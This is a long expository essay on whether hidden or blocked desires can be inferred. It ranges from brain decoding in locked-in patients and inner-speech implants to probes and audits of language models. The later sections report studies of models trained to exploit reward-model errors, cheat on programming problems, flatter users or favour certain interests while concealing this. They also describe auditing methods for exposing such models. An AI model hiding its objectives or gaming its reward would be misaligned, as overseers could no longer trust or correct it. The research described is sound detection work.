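Brain injury and paralysis can prevent almost all behaviour. Doctors usually test whether such a patient is conscious by giving instructions, such as "open your eyes", and watching for a response. Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested 353 patients at six centres by asking them to do mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis, while recording their brain activity with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp, or both. Of the 241 who made no visible response to instructions, 60 did the mental tasks, judging by their brain activity.

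About a quarter of the patients who seemed unresponsive passed the brain test, which showed that they could understand an instruction and carry it out mentally. But the test misses many people who can do this. Of another 112 patients who could visibly follow instructions, only 38% passed. A patient who fails may therefore still be able to want things.

Passing the test doesn't show what the patient wants, either; someone has to ask. Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) described a man diagnosed as being in a vegetative state who could answer questions in a scanner by imagining playing tennis for one answer and walking through familiar places for the other. He correctly answered five of six questions about his life and gave no readable answer to the sixth.

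Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) used a brain implant to communicate with a 34-year-old man who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was completely locked in, which means he was awake but couldn't reliably control even his eyes. Surgeons implanted two small arrays of electrodes in his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. A computer turned the firing rate of his neurons into a tone, which he learned to raise or lower to answer "yes" or "no" as the computer read out groups of letters and then single letters. He spelled about one letter a minute and produced something intelligible on 44 of the 107 days he used the system. He asked for soup and beer, and to hear an album by the band Tool at high volume.

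There was good reason to be cautious about such reports, because in 2019 a journal retracted a paper in which some of the same researchers had described yes-or-no answers from locked-in patients. A single "yes" is hard to check when the patient can't confirm it in any other way, but whole sentences are much less likely to appear by accident. Putnam's scientists could trust brain waves that decoded into coherent complaints about pain for the same reason.

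These patients were speaking, though through an unusual channel. A good test of whether something is speech is whether the person could use it to lie, and the man with the implant could have spelled out that he hated Tool. He decided when to raise the tone and what to spell, so his carers learned only what he chose to tell them. A scan that detected his wish for beer before he had spelled anything would have been a different kind of evidence, because he wouldn't have chosen to give it.

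Still, his case is the closest anyone has come to a blocked desire. Before the operation, his wish for a particular album presumably existed but affected nothing he did, whatever happened around him. That wish met the definition of a blocked desire if trying doesn't count as doing something. But the disease blocked all his desires equally, between the brain and the muscles, whereas the accountant's filter blocks only one, before she tries to act on it.

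Stillness can also mean that a person has no unexpressed desires. The neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a woman who lay silent and almost motionless for months after a stroke, although she wasn't paralysed. After she recovered, she said that she hadn't felt trapped or desperate to speak, and that she had really had nothing to say.

### Inner speech and mental privacy

People often put their wishes into words without saying them aloud, so an observer might learn more from unspoken words than from a value signal. Earlier speech implants worked only when users physically tried to talk, which is slow and tiring for paralysed people. Kunz and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that an implant can decode sentences people imagine saying. The four participants, three with ALS and one with a brain-stem stroke, already had electrodes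 in their motor cortex. The researchers trained a program to match patterns of activity to sounds and assemble the sounds into words in real time. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got up to 74% of words right.

In that task, participants knew which sentence to imagine and wanted the machine to read it. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the machine could pick up words that people weren't trying to communicate, and to some extent it could. When participants silently counted or memorised a sequence, parts of what they were saying to themselves showed up in the recordings.

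Inner speech has been decoded from the motor cortex, even though Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes this area as less involved in imagined speech than in attempted speech. This weakens an argument that some speech implants are unlikely to pick up private thoughts. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* distinguishes implants that decode the movements of speech from those that decode meaning. Movement signals come from the last stage in the cortex before commands leave for the vocal tract, as few as two connections away from the muscles. Most studies had suggested that this stage is only weakly active unless a person deliberately tries to speak, so a device that reads it seemed unlikely to pick up thoughts the person meant to keep private.

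The researchers also found ways to stop a device from decoding private inner speech. Attempted and inner speech produce very similar brain activity but differ along what Kunz and colleagues call a "motor-intent" dimension, which a device could use to tell them apart. Another safeguard is a password. According to MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech*, decoding starts only when the user silently repeats a phrase such as "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which the system recognised with 98.75% reliability for one participant. The important errors for privacy are those in which the device starts decoding when the user hasn't thought of the phrase.

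If a device decodes thoughts only after the user thinks a password, she can keep back the very desires that a search for concealed desires is meant to find. The accountant would never think the password and then "I want to leave". The mental-privacy objection to using internal evidence is that a device either reveals what she would have said anyway or takes the decision to disclose from her. The gay man who hides his desire for fear of prison can refuse to answer questions, but if the police can read his thoughts, he has no safe place even to consider what he wants. A list experiment would hide his answer, whereas a scan would link him to a preference he hasn't expressed.

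For now, people can usually prevent a brain decoder from working on them. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fMRI to decode the gist of stories that people heard or imagined, after training the decoder on 16 hours of each person's brain activity. It failed on people who hadn't helped to train it, and participants could block it by doing sums or listing animals in their heads. But in 2025, Tang and Huth reported that they could adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning, so it seems unwise to rely on these limits lasting.

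If the accountant consented to a scan, that would remove much of the objection in the case of a concealed desire, because she would know roughly what the scan would find. With a blocked desire, she would learn something that she sincerely denies, and her employer or husband might learn it too. It is harder to say that she agreed to disclose such a desire when she agreed to be scanned.

Inner speech is also limited as evidence of desire, because people can deceive themselves in words. If an accountant tells herself every morning that her job is fine, even a perfect decoder of inner speech will output those words, whether or not she wants to leave.

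### What would count as finding a blocked desire

No study has found a human desire that leaves no trace in behaviour. The snack and crowdfunding studies detected preferences that soon showed in choices, and the locked-in man's wishes became known because he spelled them out. But no one has shown that such desires don't exist, because hardly any of these studies could have detected one.

To look for an unexpressed preference, researchers would have to start with people whose behaviour shows whether they want to leave their jobs. They could train a decoder on brain measurements from accountants who later resigned and from others who turned down good offers elsewhere, then test it on a new group of accountants. Suppose the decoder worked well and gave a strong signal of wanting to leave for a woman who denied it in every anonymous survey, turned down every offer, and answered no more slowly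 than her contented colleagues. She would be a real case of Lewis's defective calculator.

But the decoder might simply be wrong about her. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time, far better than any of the scans of people's preferences so far, and that 1% of accountants have a blocked wish to leave. Of 1,000 accountants, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 who have the wish, and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 who don't. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, or about 8%, would have a blocked desire. Ordinarily researchers would weed out the other 99 by asking more questions or waiting to see who resigned, but here everyone flagged would behave in the same way. Scanning them again would help only if the errors were random. If some contented people's brains happen to resemble those of people who want to leave, they will do so every time. (Whether the signal amounts to a desire at all is a further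 problem.)

The locked-in man's case suggests a better test, which is to find the filter and switch it off. If a drug or brief electrical stimulation could do this for an afternoon, the accountant might say that she had wanted to leave for years. But the drug might have created both the wish and her belief that it was old. To guard against this, researchers could first write down in detail what the scans implied, for instance that she wanted to make furniture rather than teach, and would give up a fifth of her pension to do it. If she then said the same without having seen the predictions, and flagged colleagues who received the drug said equally specific things that matched their own scans, chance would be a poor explanation, and so would the drug, unless it somehow gave each person a different wish that matched their earlier scan.

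Even this test ends with the person saying what she wants. It could show that someone has a desire that no experience would have brought out, but only if her filter can be opened. If it can't, researchers would have to rely on how closely her brain resembles the brains of people who eventually spoke.

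## How an internal state is identified as a desire

A resemblance between two brains is evidence of a shared desire only if someone knows which features have to match. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Someone with *black-box* knowledge knows the agent's policy. Someone with *white-box* knowledge also knows the algorithm that produces the policy, like a programmer who can step through a program whose variable names are all random strings. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds meaningful names, so the observer knows which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

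A perfect brain scan would give white-box knowledge of an agent's internal mechanism, but it would not show which internal states are desires. Suppose a digital thermostat has two unlabelled registers, one holding the number 19 and the other 21, and turns on the boiler whenever the first number is lower than the second. The natural reading is that it believes the room is at 19 degrees and wants 21. But someone could swap the roles and say that it believes the room is at 21 degrees, wants 19, and always does the opposite of what would help. Both readings fit the same circuit. The self-defeating tea-drinker raises the same problem, but here the observer can see all the wiring.

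The simplest labelling isn't the natural one here either. Armstrong describes a labelling in which the "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass signals along, and everything else counts as the part that selects actions. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where the parts begin and end.

Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what preferences are like. For example, preferences normally change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often comes with a personal crisis. In the thermostat, the first number changes all day while the second changes only when someone turns the dial, so the second is the better candidate for a preference. People have to supply these assumptions because, he thinks, observation can reveal at most the unlabelled algorithm. He leaves open whether a few assumptions would be enough to identify the preferences in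 a human brain. In the worst case, people's wants, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a great many examples wouldn't separate them.

One reader objected that preferences might not be part of the algorithm. An agent could have parameters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its preferences could be some function $f(a,b,c,d)$ that only onlookers compute. In some old mechanical thermostats, for example, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit. The metals and the width of the gap determine the temperature at which this happens, say, 21°C, but no part of the device stores that number.

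Another participant answered that every model is in some onlooker's head, including the model that draws a boundary around the agent. That seems right, but it leaves open which function $f$ to use. An onlooker can check the $f$ used for the metal strip by seeing when the heating comes on, but a completely blocked desire has no such effect to check. A careless onlooker could therefore choose an $f$ that attributes an unfounded desire to the thermostat, such as a desire to travel.

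A more hopeful suggestion in the same discussion was that an AI might discover for itself the division between what agents want and how they go about getting it, because the division saves work. For example, when hockey teams change ends for the second period, someone who has described each team as wanting the puck in a particular net has to change only that part of the description. Armstrong replied that the division comes easily to people because they already have a theory of how minds work. He thinks it is worth investigating empirically whether it would come easily to a machine without one.

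### Reasoning backwards from a signal

Neuroscientists usually study a mental state by producing it in volunteers and recording their brain activity. Decoding instead infers the state from the recording. According to *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), a brain pattern that accompanies anxiety doesn't show that a new person is anxious if other mental states also produce it.

This way of reasoning is called *reverse inference*, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of accountants who want to leave the profession and in 30% of those who don't, and that 10% want to leave. If $D$ is the desire and $S$ the signal, then

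$$P(D \mid S) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.35} \approx 0.23.$$

So an accountant with the signal probably doesn't want to leave, even though most of those who do want to leave have it.

Brain activity can be weak evidence of the mental process it is associated with. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack examined Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain associated with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19% of those that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that someone is using language by about 2.3, which raises a 50% probability to 69%. By a common convention, any factor below 3 is weak evidence.

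Another of Poldrack's examples is closer to desire. One team found that the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion is safe only if little besides reward activates the striatum. Describing the rats' experience as "reward" is also ambiguous, because wanting can occur without liking, and liking without wanting.

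Better measurements would help, since Poldrack found that activity in a small region is usually more informative than activity in a large one. Combining signals would also help. The accountants' signal multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so five signals of that quality would raise the probability from 10% to about 94% if their errors were independent. Poldrack points out that inferring mental processes from behaviour has the same limits as inferring them from brain activity.

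Blocked desires also make the 80% and 30% figures hard to interpret. To measure these rates, researchers have to sort accountants into those who want to leave and those who don't, based on what the accountants say and do. Anyone with a blocked wish to leave ends up in the wrong group. Perhaps nobody in the contented-looking group has such a wish, and the signals in that group are all false alarms. Or perhaps 37.5% of the group have one, and the signal detects 80% of these people, as usual, and never gives a false alarm. Since 80% of 37.5% is 30%, the researchers would record the same figures in both cases. Yet in the first case the signal would be no evidence that a contented-looking accountant wanted to leave, while in the second it would be proof.

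### Why the labels depend on behaviour

AI researchers can record every number inside a language model, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that they still can't identify the states they find without studying behaviour in many settings. Their first examples concern belief. Researchers look for a model's beliefs with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property off the model's activations. One early probe seemed to detect whether a statement was true, but it was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. Later probes handle negation better, but a probe that separates true statements from false ones might still be detecting which statements experts widely believe, since these are largely the true ones.

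Friedman and Duede also doubt that current probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, and her acceptance guides what she says in court much as a belief would. To tell whether she believes it or only accepts it, an observer has to change the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence while acceptance varies with the practical stakes.

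A state that makes an accountant apply for other jobs could be a wish to leave, or a feeling that she owes her family a bigger salary. Seeing whether she keeps applying after a pay rise would help to tell which it is, but examining the state more closely on the day she applies might not. Friedman and Duede consider a list of eight typical features of desire, such as a disposition to act and a tendency to notice relevant information. They suspect that even perfect access to an AI model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for telling whether it has enough of these features. That may well be true of AI models, but if the accountant could not act on her desire, some of the features, such as taking pleasure in the thought of something, would be easier to find in her internal states than in her behaviour.

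Labels are also a problem for researchers who want to test a lie detector for AI, because they need examples in which they already know that a model is trying to deceive someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough of these examples. They compare the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door, gets let out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests the second explanation.

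Animals such as dogs mostly want food, safety and mates, so an observer can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. Smith and colleagues say that people are often unsure, by contrast, of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and that many combinations of the two fit its behaviour. They define these states as Dennett does, by how well attributing them predicts behaviour, so unsurprisingly they find the states hard to label without behavioural evidence. But someone who rejects Dennett's definition would still need labelled examples to test a detector for these states, and would have just as much trouble getting them.

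*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively, from either its behaviour or its internals. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may have no internal representation of cheese.

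The paper supports this with an experiment. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers it had learned). The probes did no better than chance. This shows that such probes can fail, but not that the weights lacked the information. Someone who ran each network on a few examples from both tasks could probably have told which task it was for. The failure supports Friedman and Duede's claim that internals can't be understood without behaviour better than it supports the claim that there is nothing objective to find.

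In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) is more hopeful about identifying desires from internal states. He wants researchers to build *thought loggers*, systems that would take a full description of an AI's computations and list what the AI currently believes and wants, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess." He prefers David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, in which the observer knows all the physical facts about the subject, to Donald Davidson's earlier version, in which the observer knows only the subject's behaviour.

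Chalmers describes two principles that could be used to label a state as a belief or a desire. On the *information* principle, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with. On the *use* principle, it depends on what the state causes. Under the two principles together, the digital thermostat's first register is a belief because it tracks the temperature of the room, and its second is a desire because it determines when the boiler stops.

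But applying these principles requires observing the registers in operation. Training a probe also requires examples where the researcher already knows the answer, and Chalmers concedes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals without independent information about the goals. He also thinks that acting on one's desires in the light of one's beliefs is plausibly part of having them. A strict version of that view would exclude the accountant's blocked wish from the log. His use principle is looser because it counts effects on further processing as well as on behaviour, so the wish might still be logged if it shaped what she imagined or planned.

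### Learning what a state does where it is free to act

None of these arguments requires the behaviour to be the accountant's own. Doctors learned what a heart attack does to an electrocardiogram largely from patients with symptoms, and they can now find signs of old heart attacks in people who never noticed having one. An observer could likewise learn what a brain state does in people who act on it, then look for the same state in someone whose filter stops it from affecting behaviour.

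If someone cut the wire between the thermostat and the boiler, the number in the second register would no longer affect anything outside the device. An engineer who had studied other thermostats of the same model would still say that this one was set to 21 degrees. Lewis reasoned the same way about his defective calculator, but here the reasoning serves as a method for identifying an internal state, and a person can use it without accepting Lewis's theory of what desires are.

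Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took both steps with AI models. They repeatedly offered Google's Gemma-3-27B a choice of two tasks and scored 6,000 tasks from its choices. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87. The pattern the probe had found also influenced choices. By adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, or the reverse, the researchers could move the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

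Gilg and colleagues next looked for the same pattern when they told the model to play an evil character. They had trained the probe only on the model's usual character, for which it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. With the evil character, it scored the harmful tasks higher. A similar probe trained on a separate model's summary of the text didn't reverse its scores, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the change.

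However, the probe worked much less well in the new setting. Its predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Assuming that the evil character wants what the usual one wants would do worse, with a correlation of −0.15. Adding the pattern while the model wrote freely could also make the evil character more evil, but it didn't measurably do this to the usual character. So the state carried over, but not with exactly the same effects. The researchers could find this out only because the evil character was free to choose.

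Extending a label to a blocked state assumes that the state means the same thing when it is blocked, and it might not. A thermostat could be designed to detect that the boiler has stopped responding and then use the second register to count the minutes since the fault, so that 21 would mean 21 minutes. A brain could change in a similar way over thirty years of never acting on a wish, and the activity that once made the accountant want to leave might now only remind her of being young.

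Smith and colleagues describe a case in which carrying a label from one setting to another would probably be a mistake. They told Gemini, Google's main AI model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming this. In other tests they gave Gemini a dramatic role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House. When they told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself, while the dramatic roles were only pretence. Someone who assumed that the model always believed it was Gemini would conclude that it was lying when it said it was Qwen.

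### Taking the block away

The obvious way to test the assumption that the register holds a target is to mend the wire. If the room then settles at 21 degrees, the register was probably holding a target all along. It would be better to test several thermostats whose registers hold different numbers, in case mending the wire resets each of them to a factory default.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had seven language models write passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The models then processed the same text again, and during the passages about one of the zones, the researchers altered the models' activations using a pattern derived from descriptions of good and bad feelings. They then switched the pattern off and asked each model which zone it would like to continue in. In five of the seven models, a positive pattern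 robustly shifted the choice towards the zone whose passages had been altered and a negative pattern shifted it away, with stronger patterns having larger effects.

The text was identical in every condition, so the altered state was concealed from anyone reading it. The choice revealed the state but didn't show what it was. When Berg and Kaiser changed the passages to describe somebody else's visit, the effect was about the same size. The models seem to have stored something like "that zone is good" rather than "I felt good there". It took another change of circumstances to find this out, as Friedman and Duede would expect.

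With people, temporary obstacles allow a less invasive test than surgery. Suppose some accountants have visas that tie them to the firm for another two years, and scans of a few of them show the state that usually goes with looking for another job. Researchers could wait until the restriction ends and see whether these accountants leave more often than the rest. If they do, the state still indicated a desire to leave while the visa prevented them from acting on it. That would be some evidence about the accountant with the filter, but her obstacle is inside her head, so it could change the state as well as block its effect on her behaviour.

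The sceptical commenter under Christiano's essay insisted that analysing the inside of an agent isn't enough without "actually playing out counterfactuals". The method of learning a label in one setting and testing it in another also relies on a counterfactual, but one that the accountant's policy doesn't include. Her policy covers how she would respond to anything she might see or hear with her filter in place. To know what she would do without the filter, someone has to find it first by looking inside her.

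Internal evidence depends on behaviour in the sense that anyone learns what a state does by observing behaviour. But the evidence about what the accountant wants need not be in her own behaviour, or even in her whole policy. If her filter can't be opened, the label on her internal state is only as reliable as the evidence that similar states keep their meaning when blocked, and that evidence could be strong or weak.

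Removing the filter that blocks the state wouldn't settle whether the state had been a desire while it was blocked. Similarly, removing the honest bank clerk's conscience wouldn't show that the clerk had wanted to steal. Dennett could accept every measurement and still say that the accountant had only a state that could become a desire until someone removed the filter.

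## Tests on AI models with known or hidden objectives

Researchers who train an AI model to pursue a particular objective can check investigators' conclusions against it, whereas an observer who scans the accountant's brain has no independent record of her desires. The researchers then train the model to deny that it pursues the objective and give it to investigators who don't know what the objective is. The researchers can also copy the model exactly and have the investigation repeated hundreds of times with different tools.

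In these experiments, an objective is a tendency to bring about a certain kind of result in many situations, including some that training didn't cover. The model needn't feel anything about the result, so someone who thinks desire requires pleasure can accept all the findings but deny that the model wants anything. The experiments are still useful because they show how well each kind of evidence reveals a goal that an agent has but won't admit to.

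Tests on models with planted objectives can't show whether blocked desires, those that never affect behaviour, can be inferred. Researchers confirm that the training worked by watching the model act on its objective, so an objective that never affected its output would look like failed training. The planted objectives are therefore all concealed rather than blocked.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to AI agents. They call for rigorous methods for studying what motivates models before anyone makes confident claims about these systems' goals or the risks they pose.

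### Anthropic's auditing game

AI companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second AI that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

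The researchers first trained a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on AI-written documents that presented 52 errors in reward models as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. To see whether it had learned anything more general than 47 habits, they tested it on the other five and on new errors introduced only during the test. It exploited these too. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that, according to the documents, reward models gave them high scores, so the researchers could be confident that the model was trying to get high scores. They knew what it believed because they had taught it the belief, an advantage that people observing other people seldom have.

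At this point the model would readily say that it wanted high scores, so the researchers also trained it never to say so. They then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the training. Each team first investigated the model freely. It then received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams had a sample of the model's training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team failed. It had no training data and could use the model only through an API, an interface for sending it text and receiving replies.

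The game doesn't isolate the value of internal evidence, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, and the data mattered most. Once a team had found the documents about reward models, it could read the list of errors there or ask the model for everything it knew about them. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams.

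One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active until finding one about errors in reward models. However, the researchers later found that they could locate the same documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence.

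The internal method did better on a harder test. An auditor who has noticed only that the model put chocolate in an omelette can tell that something is odd, but searching the training data for similar text turns up more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some about errors in reward models. The researchers turned these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate, so they help explain the odd recipe.

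The researchers also used a behavioural method in which the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the user's as well as its own. It had been trained to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant, and the user it invented sometimes asked questions that gave the secret away. Similarly, a person who would never admit to wanting a new career might write a short story about someone who wants one.

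All these methods may have worked only because the training data openly described the objective. In the discussion under Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a reader worried that an AI might learn a hidden objective by trial and error during reinforcement learning, with no documents describing it. One of the researchers agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important to every technique they had tried.

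### Behavioural and internal tools compared

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early idea. Many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals and searches of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its results on other models might be worse.

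Better training in secrecy can defeat some behavioural methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the original game, making the model write the user's messages had revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. In the new model, both figures fell almost to zero. An AI interrogator that already knew the secret couldn't get the model to admit it either.

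One internal feature still became active whenever the model exploited an error, for instance by quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer. The same feature responded to the documents that had taught the model about the errors. But in the ordinary version of Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers didn't run a game to find out whether an auditor would have understood it. Recognising the right feature is much easier when you already know the hidden objective. The odd behaviour also remained visible, because the model had learned to hide only the reason for it.

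Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

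| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also give it many unfinished texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Also write the beginnings of many of its answers | 51.6% |
| Also push its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. They worked because a second AI wrote a wide variety of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than chatting.

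On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in secrecy, tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training in secrecy, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Extra information can do harm if it misleads the investigator. For example, when the researchers pushed a model's activations towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have.

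The best tool also depends on what is hidden. With plain chat, the investigator noticed one model's bias against regulating AI in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only praise to anyone who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped expose this. Making the model write users' messages helped because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew what to test.

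These figures show how well the tools worked for one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often wasted good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming questions, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more out of internal tools. But the tested models may be unusually easy to interpret with such tools, because training a model on one narrow task changes a small and recognisable part of it.

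Auditing can work well when a model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three tools for reading a model's activations on behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated system looked for odd behaviour, such as an unexpected coding mistake, and tested explanations for each case by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. Another AI then had to predict the results of these experiments. It predicted no better with one of the tools than with the transcript alone, although all three tools had helped in earlier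 auditing games. The tools' output usually referred to both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but hardly ever indicated whether one had led to the other.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools might do better with more complex ones, such as a model writing code to fool its grader. They also used their experiments to train models to predict what would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of cases absent from the training, so a model's reports about its own reasons may become better evidence.

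### Preferences nobody planted

Language models also have preferences that their developers didn't choose for them. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose, and found that the models tended to avoid tedium. When offered a shorter or a longer version of the same job, the models chose the shorter one more often if the job was alphabetising a list than if it was inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Their developers probably didn't want it, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work.

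The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured preferences on the Elo scale that chess players use, and such questions scored 310 points lower. On that scale, the model's chance of picking the lower-scoring of two otherwise similar questions is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{310/400}} \approx 0.14,$$

or about one time in seven. The researchers call this *covert sycophancy*. Someone who read only the model's answers could miss it, because the model avoids saying unwelcome things by answering something else. The preference is concealed in ordinary use, and a forced choice brings it out.

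*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for preferences of this kind inside Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues traced a preference from the usual character to an evil one. The researcher scored 10,000 tasks based on Gemma's choices among them, then trained a probe to predict each score from Gemma's activations as it read that task alone. For pairs of new tasks, the probe predicted Gemma's choice correctly 77% of the time. For people who looked at snacks or consumer goods before choosing between them, predictions from brain scans were correct 56% to 61% of the time.

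A probe could predict Gemma's preferences just by recognising topics. Gemma likes mathematics, so a probe that detected mathematics would often be right. To test for this, the researcher trained the probe on 11 topics and tested it on a twelfth. The correlation between its scores and Gemma's preferences dropped only from 0.86 to 0.82, whereas a program that used only the meaning of the text reached 0.35. The probe also tracked changes in Gemma's preferences. When the researcher told Gemma that it hated cheese, Gemma's choices and the probe's scores shifted together. But the probe failed when Gemma played a sadist, whose preferences were nearly the reverse of Gemma's usual ones.

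The pattern the probe found had only a weak effect on Gemma's choices. The researcher strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other, which changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. This was tested only on pairs of tasks where Gemma's choice already varied. A random pattern had no effect, so the influence seems to be real. Gilg and colleagues almost completely reversed the same model's choices, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers find and apply the pattern. If the weaker figure is more typical, the pattern is a good indicator of Gemma's preferences but plays only a small part in causing its choices.

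Other researchers infer a model's priorities from difficult decisions without looking inside. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models information about patients. The model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers asked separately how likely the disease was, since the same decision could reflect different priorities combined with different beliefs. Let $p$ be that probability, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case. Diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_{FP}$ and ruling it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, so diagnosing is better when

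$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

A model that starts flagging cases when their probability reaches 10% treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The costs the researchers inferred this way accounted for 61% to 82% of a model's decisions, while the costs the models stated when asked accounted for only 24% to 58%. Some of this difference arises because the researchers chose the inferred costs to fit those same decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference almost disappeared when the researchers asked about particular cases. But it is large for the other models, which is a good reason not to rely on what a model says its priorities are.

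The inferred costs weren't stable, though. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even one the model had given earlier, the model became less willing to defer. An observer using this method would conclude that the model had become more averse to deferring. Its priorities may depend on whether the prompt contains a probability, or it may not weigh costs and probabilities in the way the method assumes. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes only a model's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

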